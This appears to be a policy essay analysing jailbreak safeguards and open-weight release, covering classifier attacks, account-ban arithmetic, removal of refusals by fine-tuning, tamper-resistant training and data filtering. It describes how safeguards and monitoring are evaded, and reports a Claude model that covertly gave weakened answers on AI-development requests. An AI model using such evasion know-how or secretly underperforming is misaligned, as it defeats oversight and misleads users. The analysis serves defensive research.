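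Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability. None got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The attackers included outsiders as well as Anthropic staff. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions. Still, Anthropic chose the questions, set the criteria for success and published the result.

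The probe is an example of what a developer can do when it runs the model itself. Anthropic argues that an attacker can use a prompt to manipulate the model's final output, but will find it much harder to manipulate the internal states, which a user of the service cannot see.

Jailbreaks also tend to make a model worse at its job, but this now looks like a less dependable protection. Anthropic saw scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fall from 74% to as low as 32% under some attacks. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports an automated attack that mostly evaded Anthropic's latest deployed biology classifier on three Claude models while reducing their ability by less than 5%.

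### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and exploit an already public weakness in the first, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of defence, and expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else.

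In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) says the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The difference between kinds of request helps explain why outsiders get contradictory impressions. A company can report in its system card that a new model held up well, and somebody can post a jailbreak of it the same week. Both can be right if they are about different kinds of request.

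Greater intelligence does not seem to make models much harder to jailbreak. In a public competition in attacking AI systems, run by the institute and the company Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and in training against jailbreaks. He also fairly calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". A jailbreak that takes a specialist seven hours might take a beginner weeks, or a few minutes if a specialist has shared the result.

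In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, reported tests of publicly known jailbreaks on four closed models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers broke the jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and recombined them automatically. They ran the same 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 assembled by experts, against the four models. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

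| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last two costs, from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are lower bounds. Zero successes in 1,000 random tries is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to three or four in a thousand, so the test cannot rule out a very rare jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also excluded every method that adapts to the target's responses, including the strongest attacks. Their figures describe what an attacker with good tools would achieve with fairly little effort.

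Keeping a model's weights private does not appear to be a safeguard in itself. Google and xAI withhold the weights of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, yet a working jailbreak of either model cost less than a year of payments on many phone contracts. Protection depended on the developer's effort, which was uneven even within xAI. Experts found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, where they had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, but the newer model did as badly or worse in the other four areas.

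The two strongest models aren't fully secure either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that sustained automated attacks drew 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from its update, Fable 5.1, even though half as many families of attack were used on the update. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because a model can give hundreds of harmful answers even if no single technique works on most of the requests in a domain. These counts also don't show how much effort each answer took, or whether the answers together would get anyone through a long and difficult project.

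### What a search costs in accounts

In February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a fully automated black-box attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.

The attack cost only about $330 against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's, but the UK AI Security Institute spent months developing it. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The attack also took about 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other, and the classifiers flagged a large number of them. The companies had exempted the institute's accounts from bans, but the institute notes that repeated flags would probably have led to the closure of ordinary accounts.

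A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a search needs *N* queries, the classifier flags a share *f* of them, and the provider closes an account after *k* flags. An account then lasts for about *k*/*f* queries, and the search uses up

*N* ÷ (*k*/*f*) = *Nf*/*k* accounts.

The numbers in the following table are illustrative. Only the size of *N* is connected to the institute's attack, and the values of *k* are not based on any provider's actual rules.

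| Illustrative case | *N* | *f* | *k* | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 700,000 | 50% | 50 | 7,000 |
| Stricter provider | 700,000 | 50% | 10 | 35,000 |
| Attacker who triggers fewer flags | 700,000 | 2% | 50 | 280 |
| Lenient provider | 700,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 35 |
| Provider that never closes accounts | 700,000 | 50% | no limit | 1 |

In the first case, an attack that costs a few hundred dollars in queries also requires 7,000 accounts. If each fake or stolen account costs $5, also an illustrative figure, that adds $35,000 and considerable effort. In the last case, the classifier is just as accurate, but the attack needs only one account. So the strength of the defence depends heavily on what the provider does after the classifier raises a flag.

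An attacker can reduce *f*, but probably not to zero. If the only feedback is whether a request went through, an attacker who is never blocked learns very little. The provider is constrained too, because honest users also set off classifiers. At the 0.05% rate of wrongful refusals that Anthropic measured, an ordinary customer would collect 50 flags after about 100,000 harmless requests. A virologist might trip a biology classifier with 2% of her requests, and would then reach 50 flags after 2,500. A provider that sets *k* very low will therefore close the accounts of some of the people it most wants to keep, unless a person reviews each case.

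The formula assumes that accounts are unconnected and that the provider closes each one promptly. Real providers may do better or worse. If 7,000 accounts pay in similar ways and send similar requests, a provider that compares them might close them all at once, long before the search finishes. The institute recommends this kind of monitoring across many interactions because it thinks that improving how a classifier judges single exchanges may not be enough against automated attacks. But a provider that reviews its flags only once a month might not find the accounts until the attacker has left.

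None of this applies to a private copy of a model, where the developer can't detect the same search. Some of what an attacker learns in private may also work on closed models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview from September 2026, covers jailbreaks found on small open models that then worked on frontier systems. But open models don't include a closed model's classifiers, so the attacker would still have to test against those on the developer's servers.

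### A service that hardly resisted

The safeguards on DeepSeek's own servers did little in a May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek publishes this model's weights and also sells access to it. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked it through the official API, so they had no more access than any paying customer.

The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Three attacks that needed no advanced expertise then succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area. Each took between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours of effort. The quickest was also the most successful, at 100%. It had been posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked on the new one unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

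Struppek and colleagues tested the jailbreak through DeepSeek's own servers, so it would presumably have worked just as well if DeepSeek had never released the weights. They conclude that nobody can repair weights after release, but the jailbreak was already public, and DeepSeek could have trained the new model against it or put a classifier in front of the model to recognise the text.

DeepSeek had less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to guard its service, because anyone it blocked could download the model and run it elsewhere. A strong classifier on the official API would mostly have inconvenienced people without the hardware or patience to do that. Publishing the weights may therefore weaken the case for guarding the service as well. But companies that withhold their weights can also leave large gaps in their safeguards, as happened with Grok 4.5.

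The quickest attack on DeepSeek required only the ability to send a message, while the other two relied on additional parts of the request that the API lets customers write. The UK AI Security Institute warns that more permissive access, including fine-tuning services, can add weaknesses that are hard to fix. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore still offer access that helps attackers.

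The success rates do not show whether DeepSeek would have noticed the attacks later and closed the accounts. But an attacker with a 15-minute jailbreak that works every time could have most of the answers before anyone looked. DeepSeek seems to have made little use of its ability to block requests.

### What a proof about filters leaves open

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some models, no efficient outside filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. This appears to support the possible objection that better classifiers only delay a successful attack.

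The paper's first theorem, in its informal version, applies to any source *G* of harmless prompts that is varied enough to be hard to predict. For any such *G*, there is a model *M′* that produces harmful output when given hostile prompts from a source *G′*, which runs about as fast as *G*. No filter that runs significantly faster than *M′* can tell these prompts apart from prompts from *G*.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

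- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly in such a way that nobody can open it without doing a set amount of computation. Cryptographers have had a candidate since 1996, though its security is itself an assumption.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model. This is often true in practice, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and costly.
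- The filter's designers can send the model queries during training, but the filter cannot use the model's weights.

Intuitively, if a model does more computation than the filter, it can find a meaning in a prompt that the filter doesn't run long enough to find.

A second theorem covers filters that also read the answer, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It assumes that the harm is hard to recognise from the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They grant that a filter is trivial to build when anyone can easily see that an answer is harmful. Plain instructions for making a known toxin seem closer to this easy case, although an attacker may try to get them in disguised form.

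So the theorems rule out a guarantee that an external filter that uses little compute will work for every possible model. They don't establish how many hours or dollars it takes to break a particular model. *M′* is a model constructed for the proof, with a special mode that the hostile prompts trigger, and nobody has shown that Claude or GPT-5.6 behaves like it. The accompanying experiments suggest that small filters are weak in practice. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, about 34% got past one public filter and 79% got past another. But both filters are far smaller than a frontier model, and Anthropic's classifiers have a much better record.

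Anthropic's newer system also falls partly outside the theorem's assumptions, because its probe reads the internal states of the model it protects. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and they want government auditors to have the access that a closed model's developer already has.

Counting flags would not help against the prompts in the theorem, which are constructed to look no more suspicious than harmless ones. The proof supplies these prompts for *M′*, but someone attacking a real model first has to find them. The automated attack of February 2026 needed hundreds of thousands of queries to find something less perfect.

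### Cheaply, repeatedly and unseen

The safeguards of every closed model the UK institute had tested by the end of 2025 can be broken, and the same is probably true of the ones since. But the critics' case against withholding weights requires attackers to break safeguards repeatedly, with few resources and without being detected.

The price of getting help with an attack depends on which models can provide it. FAR.AI points out that if one model refuses an attacker, they can try another. A company's safeguards therefore matter most for tasks that only its model can do. If Grok 4.5 can help with an attack as well as Fable 5 can, that help costs roughly $58, and Anthropic's stronger safeguards protect very little. If only Fable 5 is capable enough, the attacker has to deal with Anthropic's classifiers.

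Using a jailbreak repeatedly is easier than finding one. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a project needs answers to 30 questions and that a jailbreak works three times out of four. If each retry has the same chance, the attacker needs about 40 attempts, of which ten fail. Even if the classifier flags all ten failures, a provider that closes accounts after 50 flags will not close the attacker's account. Account closures are therefore a much better defence against finding a jailbreak than against using a finished one. An attacker who gets a working jailbreak from a forum skips the search, as anyone could have done with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

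None of these tests measured how often attackers go undetected. Anthropic invited the participants in its demonstration and did not ban them, the UK institute used exempt accounts, and FAR.AI recorded whether a model answered, not whether its developer noticed. The case for detection rests mostly on what companies say about their monitoring and on arithmetic like the example above. The developer of a closed model receives every question, including those that get past the safeguards, but whether anyone reviews them in time depends on the company and probably varies at least as much as the price of a jailbreak.

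## What attackers gain when weights are public

Searching for a jailbreak on a private copy of a model takes only computing time, because no developer can close the attacker's account. Many attackers with the weights wouldn't bother, though, because they can change the model itself.

### How the information advantage reverses

Publishing the weights reverses the information advantage that a closed model gives its developer, because attackers can study everything that was released without the developer seeing any of what they do with it.

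An attacker can start by running the model without the developer's external safeguards. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai described several layers of protection for GLM-5.3: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The download includes only the effects of the training.

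The attacker can also retrain the model. Safety training comes late, when the weights already contain most of what the model knows, so a refusal often hides an ability without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. A little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden ability back.

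Attackers who have the weights can also read the model's internal states and alter them while the model runs. This access has helped them write better jailbreak prompts for language models less than one might expect, but they don't need better prompts if they can edit the weights.

Attackers also gain time. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer may learn from every failed attack, because staff can study it and retrain a classifier. When attackers run the model privately, only they learn from their failures. The developer had to settle on its safeguards by the release date, but attackers can keep trying for years, using methods nobody had thought of when the model came out.

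When weights are public, an attacker has the same file as the developer and can do the same things to it, including the kind of training that produced the model's refusals. The developer still knows more about how the model was made, and usually has more computing power and more skilled staff.

An attacker with the weights can examine a finished defence, whereas the developer had to guess at attacks that did not yet exist. The developer also needed one model that would be useful to everybody and still refuse the few who meant harm, while the attacker needs only one harmful ability to work and can keep an unaltered copy of the model for everything else.

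### What it cost to remove GLM-5.3's refusals

The clearest figures on how much this access helps attackers come from tests of GLM-5.3. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In Anthropic's tests, it came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building working attacks. It refused when asked outright to attack a critical system, but in a simulated setting, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

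*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's results, separates the three methods behind that range. Anthropic tried each method 50 times.

| Access the attacker needed | How often GLM-5.3 complied | Result with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | 64% | Anthropic tried it, and Claude refused |
| Control over text that the model treats as its own | 92% | Anthropic's API does not allow it |
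| The weights | 100% | Outsiders do not have the weights |

The 64% comes from only 50 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. The last column matters more. Claude had to resist only the messages, because Anthropic does not give customers the access that the other two methods require. That protection is a real benefit of closed release. Fasano and colleagues are right that "these attacks did not succeed" against safeguarded Claude models, but this is not evidence that Claude's own training is any harder to undo.

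Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals using about 2,200 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one specialised AI chip), which cost roughly $4,400. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The altered one refused 2–12% and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced with the method would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200.

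FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, a closed model, at about $58 by random search. Anthropic spent about 75 times as much on GLM-5.3. But xAI can fix Grok 4.5 overnight so that a jailbreak stops working, while the altered GLM-5.3 will keep working as long as somebody has a copy. Also, only one person has to pay for the alteration. Vonk notes that modified versions were online within days of the release, and anyone who downloads one gets the result for free.

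Attackers who download a model's weights still have to run the model. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so a laptop isn't enough, but anyone who can rent a suitable server can run it. The company renting out the server may know who the customer is, but it would not normally read the model's output.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that self-hosting lets people circumvent safeguards "regardless of their robustness", but CAISI did not measure this. It left the model's refusal training in place, attacked it only with prompts, and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, includes such a measurement. Interest in the problem extends beyond Z.ai's competitors. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in West Point's counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, discusses terrorist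 misuse of open models without refusals.

### How much of the difference is due to openness

Anthropic compared an open model from one company with closed models from another. The two companies differ in how much they invest in safeguards as well as in whether they publish weights, so the result mixes two effects. To separate them, let *S*(model, access) be the share of harmful tasks that an attacker with a given budget can get a model to perform. Then

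*S*(GLM, weights) − *S*(Claude, service) = openness gap + effort gap,

where

- openness gap = *S*(GLM, weights) − *S*(GLM, service)
- effort gap = *S*(GLM, service) − *S*(Claude, service).

The openness gap is what attackers gained because Z.ai published the weights. The effort gap would exist even if Z.ai had kept them.

Anthropic's figures put the total gap at 100 percentage points, from 0% for Claude to 100% for GLM-5.3 with edited weights. They don't show how much of that is the effort gap and how much is the openness gap, because the split depends on how well Z.ai's own screening works against attackers who can only send messages to its service. If the screening catches none of the messages that worked 64% of the time, the effort gap is 64 points and the openness gap is 36. If it catches all of them, the openness gap is the full 100.

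As a competitor of Z.ai, Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer a large openness gap. Vonk points out that Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" and does not mention the two weeks Z.ai spent testing and strengthening its safeguards. Both accounts can be true, since whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks turned out to be removable. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can check Anthropic's main result, because the weights are public.

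FAR.AI, which does not sell models, found a similar contrast within a single open model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. A bypass that used the same short text every time raised this to as much as 99.4%, and it worked in every area FAR.AI tested.

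The 0.3% figure mostly reflects how the model responds to people who make no effort to get around a refusal, though it would look very good in a system card. The bypass requires the kind of control over the model's text that Anthropic's API doesn't allow. A company hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore block the bypass without changing the weights, but someone with a private copy could always re-enable it.

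CAISI's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of publishing weights from that of developers' effort on safeguards. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, with the developers' classifiers switched on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without anything Z.ai adds on its service, and warns that tests of Z.ai's API might have come out differently. The comparison does realistically reflect the choice an attacker faces.

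The same tests suggest that Z.ai made a real effort to have GLM-5.2 refuse harmful requests. The model declined most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the safeguards of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 also allow help with this kind of work. Attackers can leave their purpose out of a request whether or not they have access to a model's weights.

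Closed models have similar weaknesses when their developers give customers enough access. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that a fine-tuning attack worked on an open-weight version of DeepSeek R1 and on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune. Those models are old now. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards of July 2026 to more than a year of steady investment, and says known defences existed for every weakness FAR.AI found in the other models. If publishing weights gives a company less reason to invest in safeguards, as it may have for DeepSeek, some of the gap in effort is an indirect effect of openness.

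To measure the openness gap properly, researchers would have to attack one model twice, first through the developer's service with every safeguard running and then from the downloaded weights. Both times the attackers should have:

- the same skill, hours and money
- the same list of harmful tasks
- freedom to use the best method their access allows
- a grader who checks whether the help was correct and useful, because an altered model may comply and be wrong.

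The researchers should also record whether the developer noticed. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot would be suitable subjects because each publishes weights and runs a service. Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same with one of its closed models, but would have to run the second half in-house or lend the weights to an evaluator. That version would be more informative because it would show how much protection a well-defended model loses when it no longer runs on the developer's servers.

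None of these tests covers an open model whose developer spent as much on safeguards as Anthropic does. Someone running such a model privately could leave out classifiers and monitoring like those around Claude, so its developer would have to build the protection into the weights.

### Refusals that are meant to survive retraining

Tamper-resistant training is one way to try to preserve safeguards when weights are public. It aims to make a model keep refusing harmful requests even after someone has tried to retrain it, whereas ordinary safety training makes the model refuse as released.

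Write θ for the weights, *H*(θ) for how readily a model with those weights gives harmful answers, and *U*(θ) for how much usefulness it has lost. The number λ sets how much the developer cares about usefulness. Ordinary safety training looks for weights that minimise

*H*(θ) + λ*U*(θ).

Let *a*(θ) be the weights after an attack *a*. Tamper-resistant training minimises

E[*H*(*a*(θ))] + λ*U*(θ),

where E is the average over a set of simulated attacks. In practice, the developer retrains a copy of the model for a few steps, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack achieves less, and repeats this many times. A method called TAR works in this way.

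A related method, SEAM, compares the weight changes that would improve the model at harmful tasks with those that would improve it at harmless ones, and pushes the two in opposite directions. An attacker who retrains the model for harmful tasks should then end up with a model that is bad at everything.

Both methods prepare the model for attackers who retrain it, but attackers can use other techniques. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simple attacks without any retraining raised success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The "below 10%" figure slightly overstates how well the defences worked before these attacks, because one protected model already gave harmful answers 29% of the time on one test.

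The models tested had 1 to 8 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and most of the tests covered only TAR and SEAM. Newer methods may do better. TAR generally held up better than SEAM, but it lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge much more. An 8-billion-weight model scored 68% without either defence, 63% with SEAM and 47% with TAR. Few developers would accept a drop as large as TAR's in a model they hoped people would use.

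Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, which reduced the success of these attacks by 10–20%. No combination they tried brought it back to its pre-attack level. They attribute this to the knowledge the model retains even when it refuses to answer, and conclude that robust protection will require removing that knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can try to do this by removing dangerous material from the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

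The researchers first listed terms that are common in papers on dual-use biology. A simple program searched the training documents for these terms, and more than 90% passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept those that appeared harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

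O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons work but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the standard questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a second test, in which the models could not compare the choices, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

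The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Other researchers had undone earlier defences within several hundred steps. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid one of the defences added after training, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

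Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $70 at the $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. The same retraining would cost far more on a frontier model, which is much larger, but a serious attacker could also spend far more than $70. The experiment showed that filtering beats the alternatives by a wide margin, but it did not measure how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat filtering.

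An attacker who removes a model's refusals regains access to knowledge the model already has. If that knowledge was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to find it and either train the model on it or supply it with each question.

Supplying a filtered model with the information it lacks works fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal states on harmful subjects, made this attack harder, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

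How much attackers gain from public weights depends on what they lacked. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the dangerous text with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right for facts that are easy to look up. It is less convincing for someone who has the papers but can't follow them, because a capable model could explain them, connect them and help when an experiment fails. The study's 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test this. The researchers also didn't train them as chatbots, and the questions measured only factual knowledge.

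In one experiment, the researchers expected that training a model on documents containing false biology would protect it further, but the documents often improved its score on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect the documents made the model more familiar with biological concepts in general, which helped it guess.

Developers that withhold their weights can filter their training data too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the dual-use material in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. Filtering would also limit the damage if somebody stole the weights, which a classifier on the server can't do.

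### Trimming a hacking skill

Moonshot has applied a version of this idea to a much larger model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the launch post unusually frank about how Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

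The method is probably less thorough than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could limit what it added in that later training, but anything the base model had already learned about hacking would remain.

The model kept a good deal of ability despite Moonshot's cut. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for trusted partners. The cut may still have had an effect, since the untrimmed model might have done better, and breaking into a network takes other skills besides writing exploits.

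Hacking skills may be harder to keep out of a model than dangerous biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues showed on a small scale that a developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data and still have a good general model. But finding a flaw in software draws on the same understanding of code as fixing one, and Moonshot wants its model to be excellent at coding.

### Measuring the worst case before release

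Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model in biology with access to web browsing, and in hacking with security exercises.

The researchers compared the highest capability an attacker could get out of the model with the capability that open models already offer and with the level the developer considers dangerous. Release looks acceptable if the attacker's highest capability is below the dangerous level, and its effect looks small if that capability is not much above what open models already offer. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly better than existing open models.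 OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

This method accounts for the information advantage shifting to attackers once the weights are public. The researchers had everything an attacker would have after release, and more skill and computing power than most attackers. Their argument does not depend on the model's refusals lasting.

It depends on *C* staying where OpenAI measured it. People find better training methods and build better tools around old models, so an attacker in 2027 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI's researchers could in 2025. The comparison with *B* can also mislead, because if each developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last open one, every release looks harmless while the total gain to attackers keeps rising. The company that wants to release the model also runs the test, although outside evaluators could repeat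 it.

Worst-case testing can show that a model is weak enough to publish safely, but it can't make a more capable model safe. If Z.ai had assumed that attackers would remove GLM-5.3's refusals, the two weeks before release would have been for deciding whether to publish the weights at all. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

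## Whether hiding the design of a safeguard helps

A company can keep a model's weights private and still publish how its safeguards work, as Anthropic did in its papers on Constitutional Classifiers. It can also release the weights without explaining how it trained the model to refuse, but that hides little, because anyone with the weights can study the refusals directly or remove them. Hiding a safeguard's design is therefore mainly an option for closed models, where attackers have to work out how the safeguard works without access to the weights.

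Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer should not depend on keeping a safeguard's design secret. In June 2026, Anthropic tried a safeguard that users weren't supposed to notice, and afterwards explained why it had thought this would work.

### The safeguard users could not see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, the 319-page system card included a passage about requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic rewrote the passage two days later, but Willison had quoted the original. The examples in the original were building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a new model's first and longest stage of training), building infrastructure to spread training over many computers, and designing specialised AI chips. Anthropic estimated that its intervention would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer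 than 0.1% of organisations.

Fable 5 openly passed flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity to an older model, but it kept answering requests about AI development, only less well. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, quotes the methods for weakening those answers in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model, add "steering vectors" to the model's internal states to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or use a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic would not tell users about any of this. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected minimal effects on the model's behaviour apart from making it less effective at developing frontier models.

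Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not mention it. The original card contradicts both points. Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 and wrote that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model in these cases. Users could therefore know that the safeguard existed, but not whether it had weakened a particular answer.

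The share of requests affected could also be much higher than 0.03% for some customers. If all the affected requests came from organisations that together sent 0.1% of Anthropic's traffic, 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1) would get a weakened answer. If those organisations sent 1% of the traffic, the share would be 3%.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still includes the company's reasons. Anthropic worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would also slow companies willing to break those terms. Critics quickly noticed that the barrier would also protect Anthropic's lead.

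The reversal came late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice.

### Why a hidden filter can be narrower

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said it had originally made the safeguard invisible because visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic later called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

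The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A visible classifier shows attackers after every attempt whether it fired, so they can gradually learn where it starts blocking. The developer can compensate with a wide safety margin, but this also blocks many harmless requests. If attackers can't tell whether the classifier fired, they learn less from each attempt, and the developer can use a smaller margin.

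Let *N* be the number of attempts an attacker needs, *q* the price of sending one request and *v* the cost of finding out whether it worked. The search then costs

*N*(*q* + *v*).

When a model visibly refuses, the cost of checking an attempt, *v*, is close to zero. If a silent filter makes the model give a deliberately mediocre answer instead, somebody has to judge the answer. For illustration, 1,000 attempts at 10 cents each cost $100 with visible refusals, but $50,100 if checking each answer takes an hour of a specialist's time at $50. A silent filter would probably also increase the number of attempts needed, *N*, because judging answers is error-prone.

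Feedback was valuable to the people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers in its February 2025 public demonstration. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) records that they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader to answer the sixth of the eight questions. Without the grader, they would have had to spend *v* on each round.

But honest customers face the same burden of checking answers, *v*. Those who know that some answers may be deliberately poor have to check everything in that area, while those who don't know will rely on bad answers. The policy was aimed at rival AI developers, who routinely measure the results of training runs and could compare Fable 5's advice with other models'. A graduate student with a small computing budget is much less likely to notice bad advice, so the concealment probably worked best on the people Anthropic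 had least reason to stop.

Visible filters also have serious drawbacks. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and says that refining the classifier first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. A reporter for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that when Anthropic made the AI-development safeguard visible, a spokesperson warned of more false positives.

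### Trust, tests and uncontested errors

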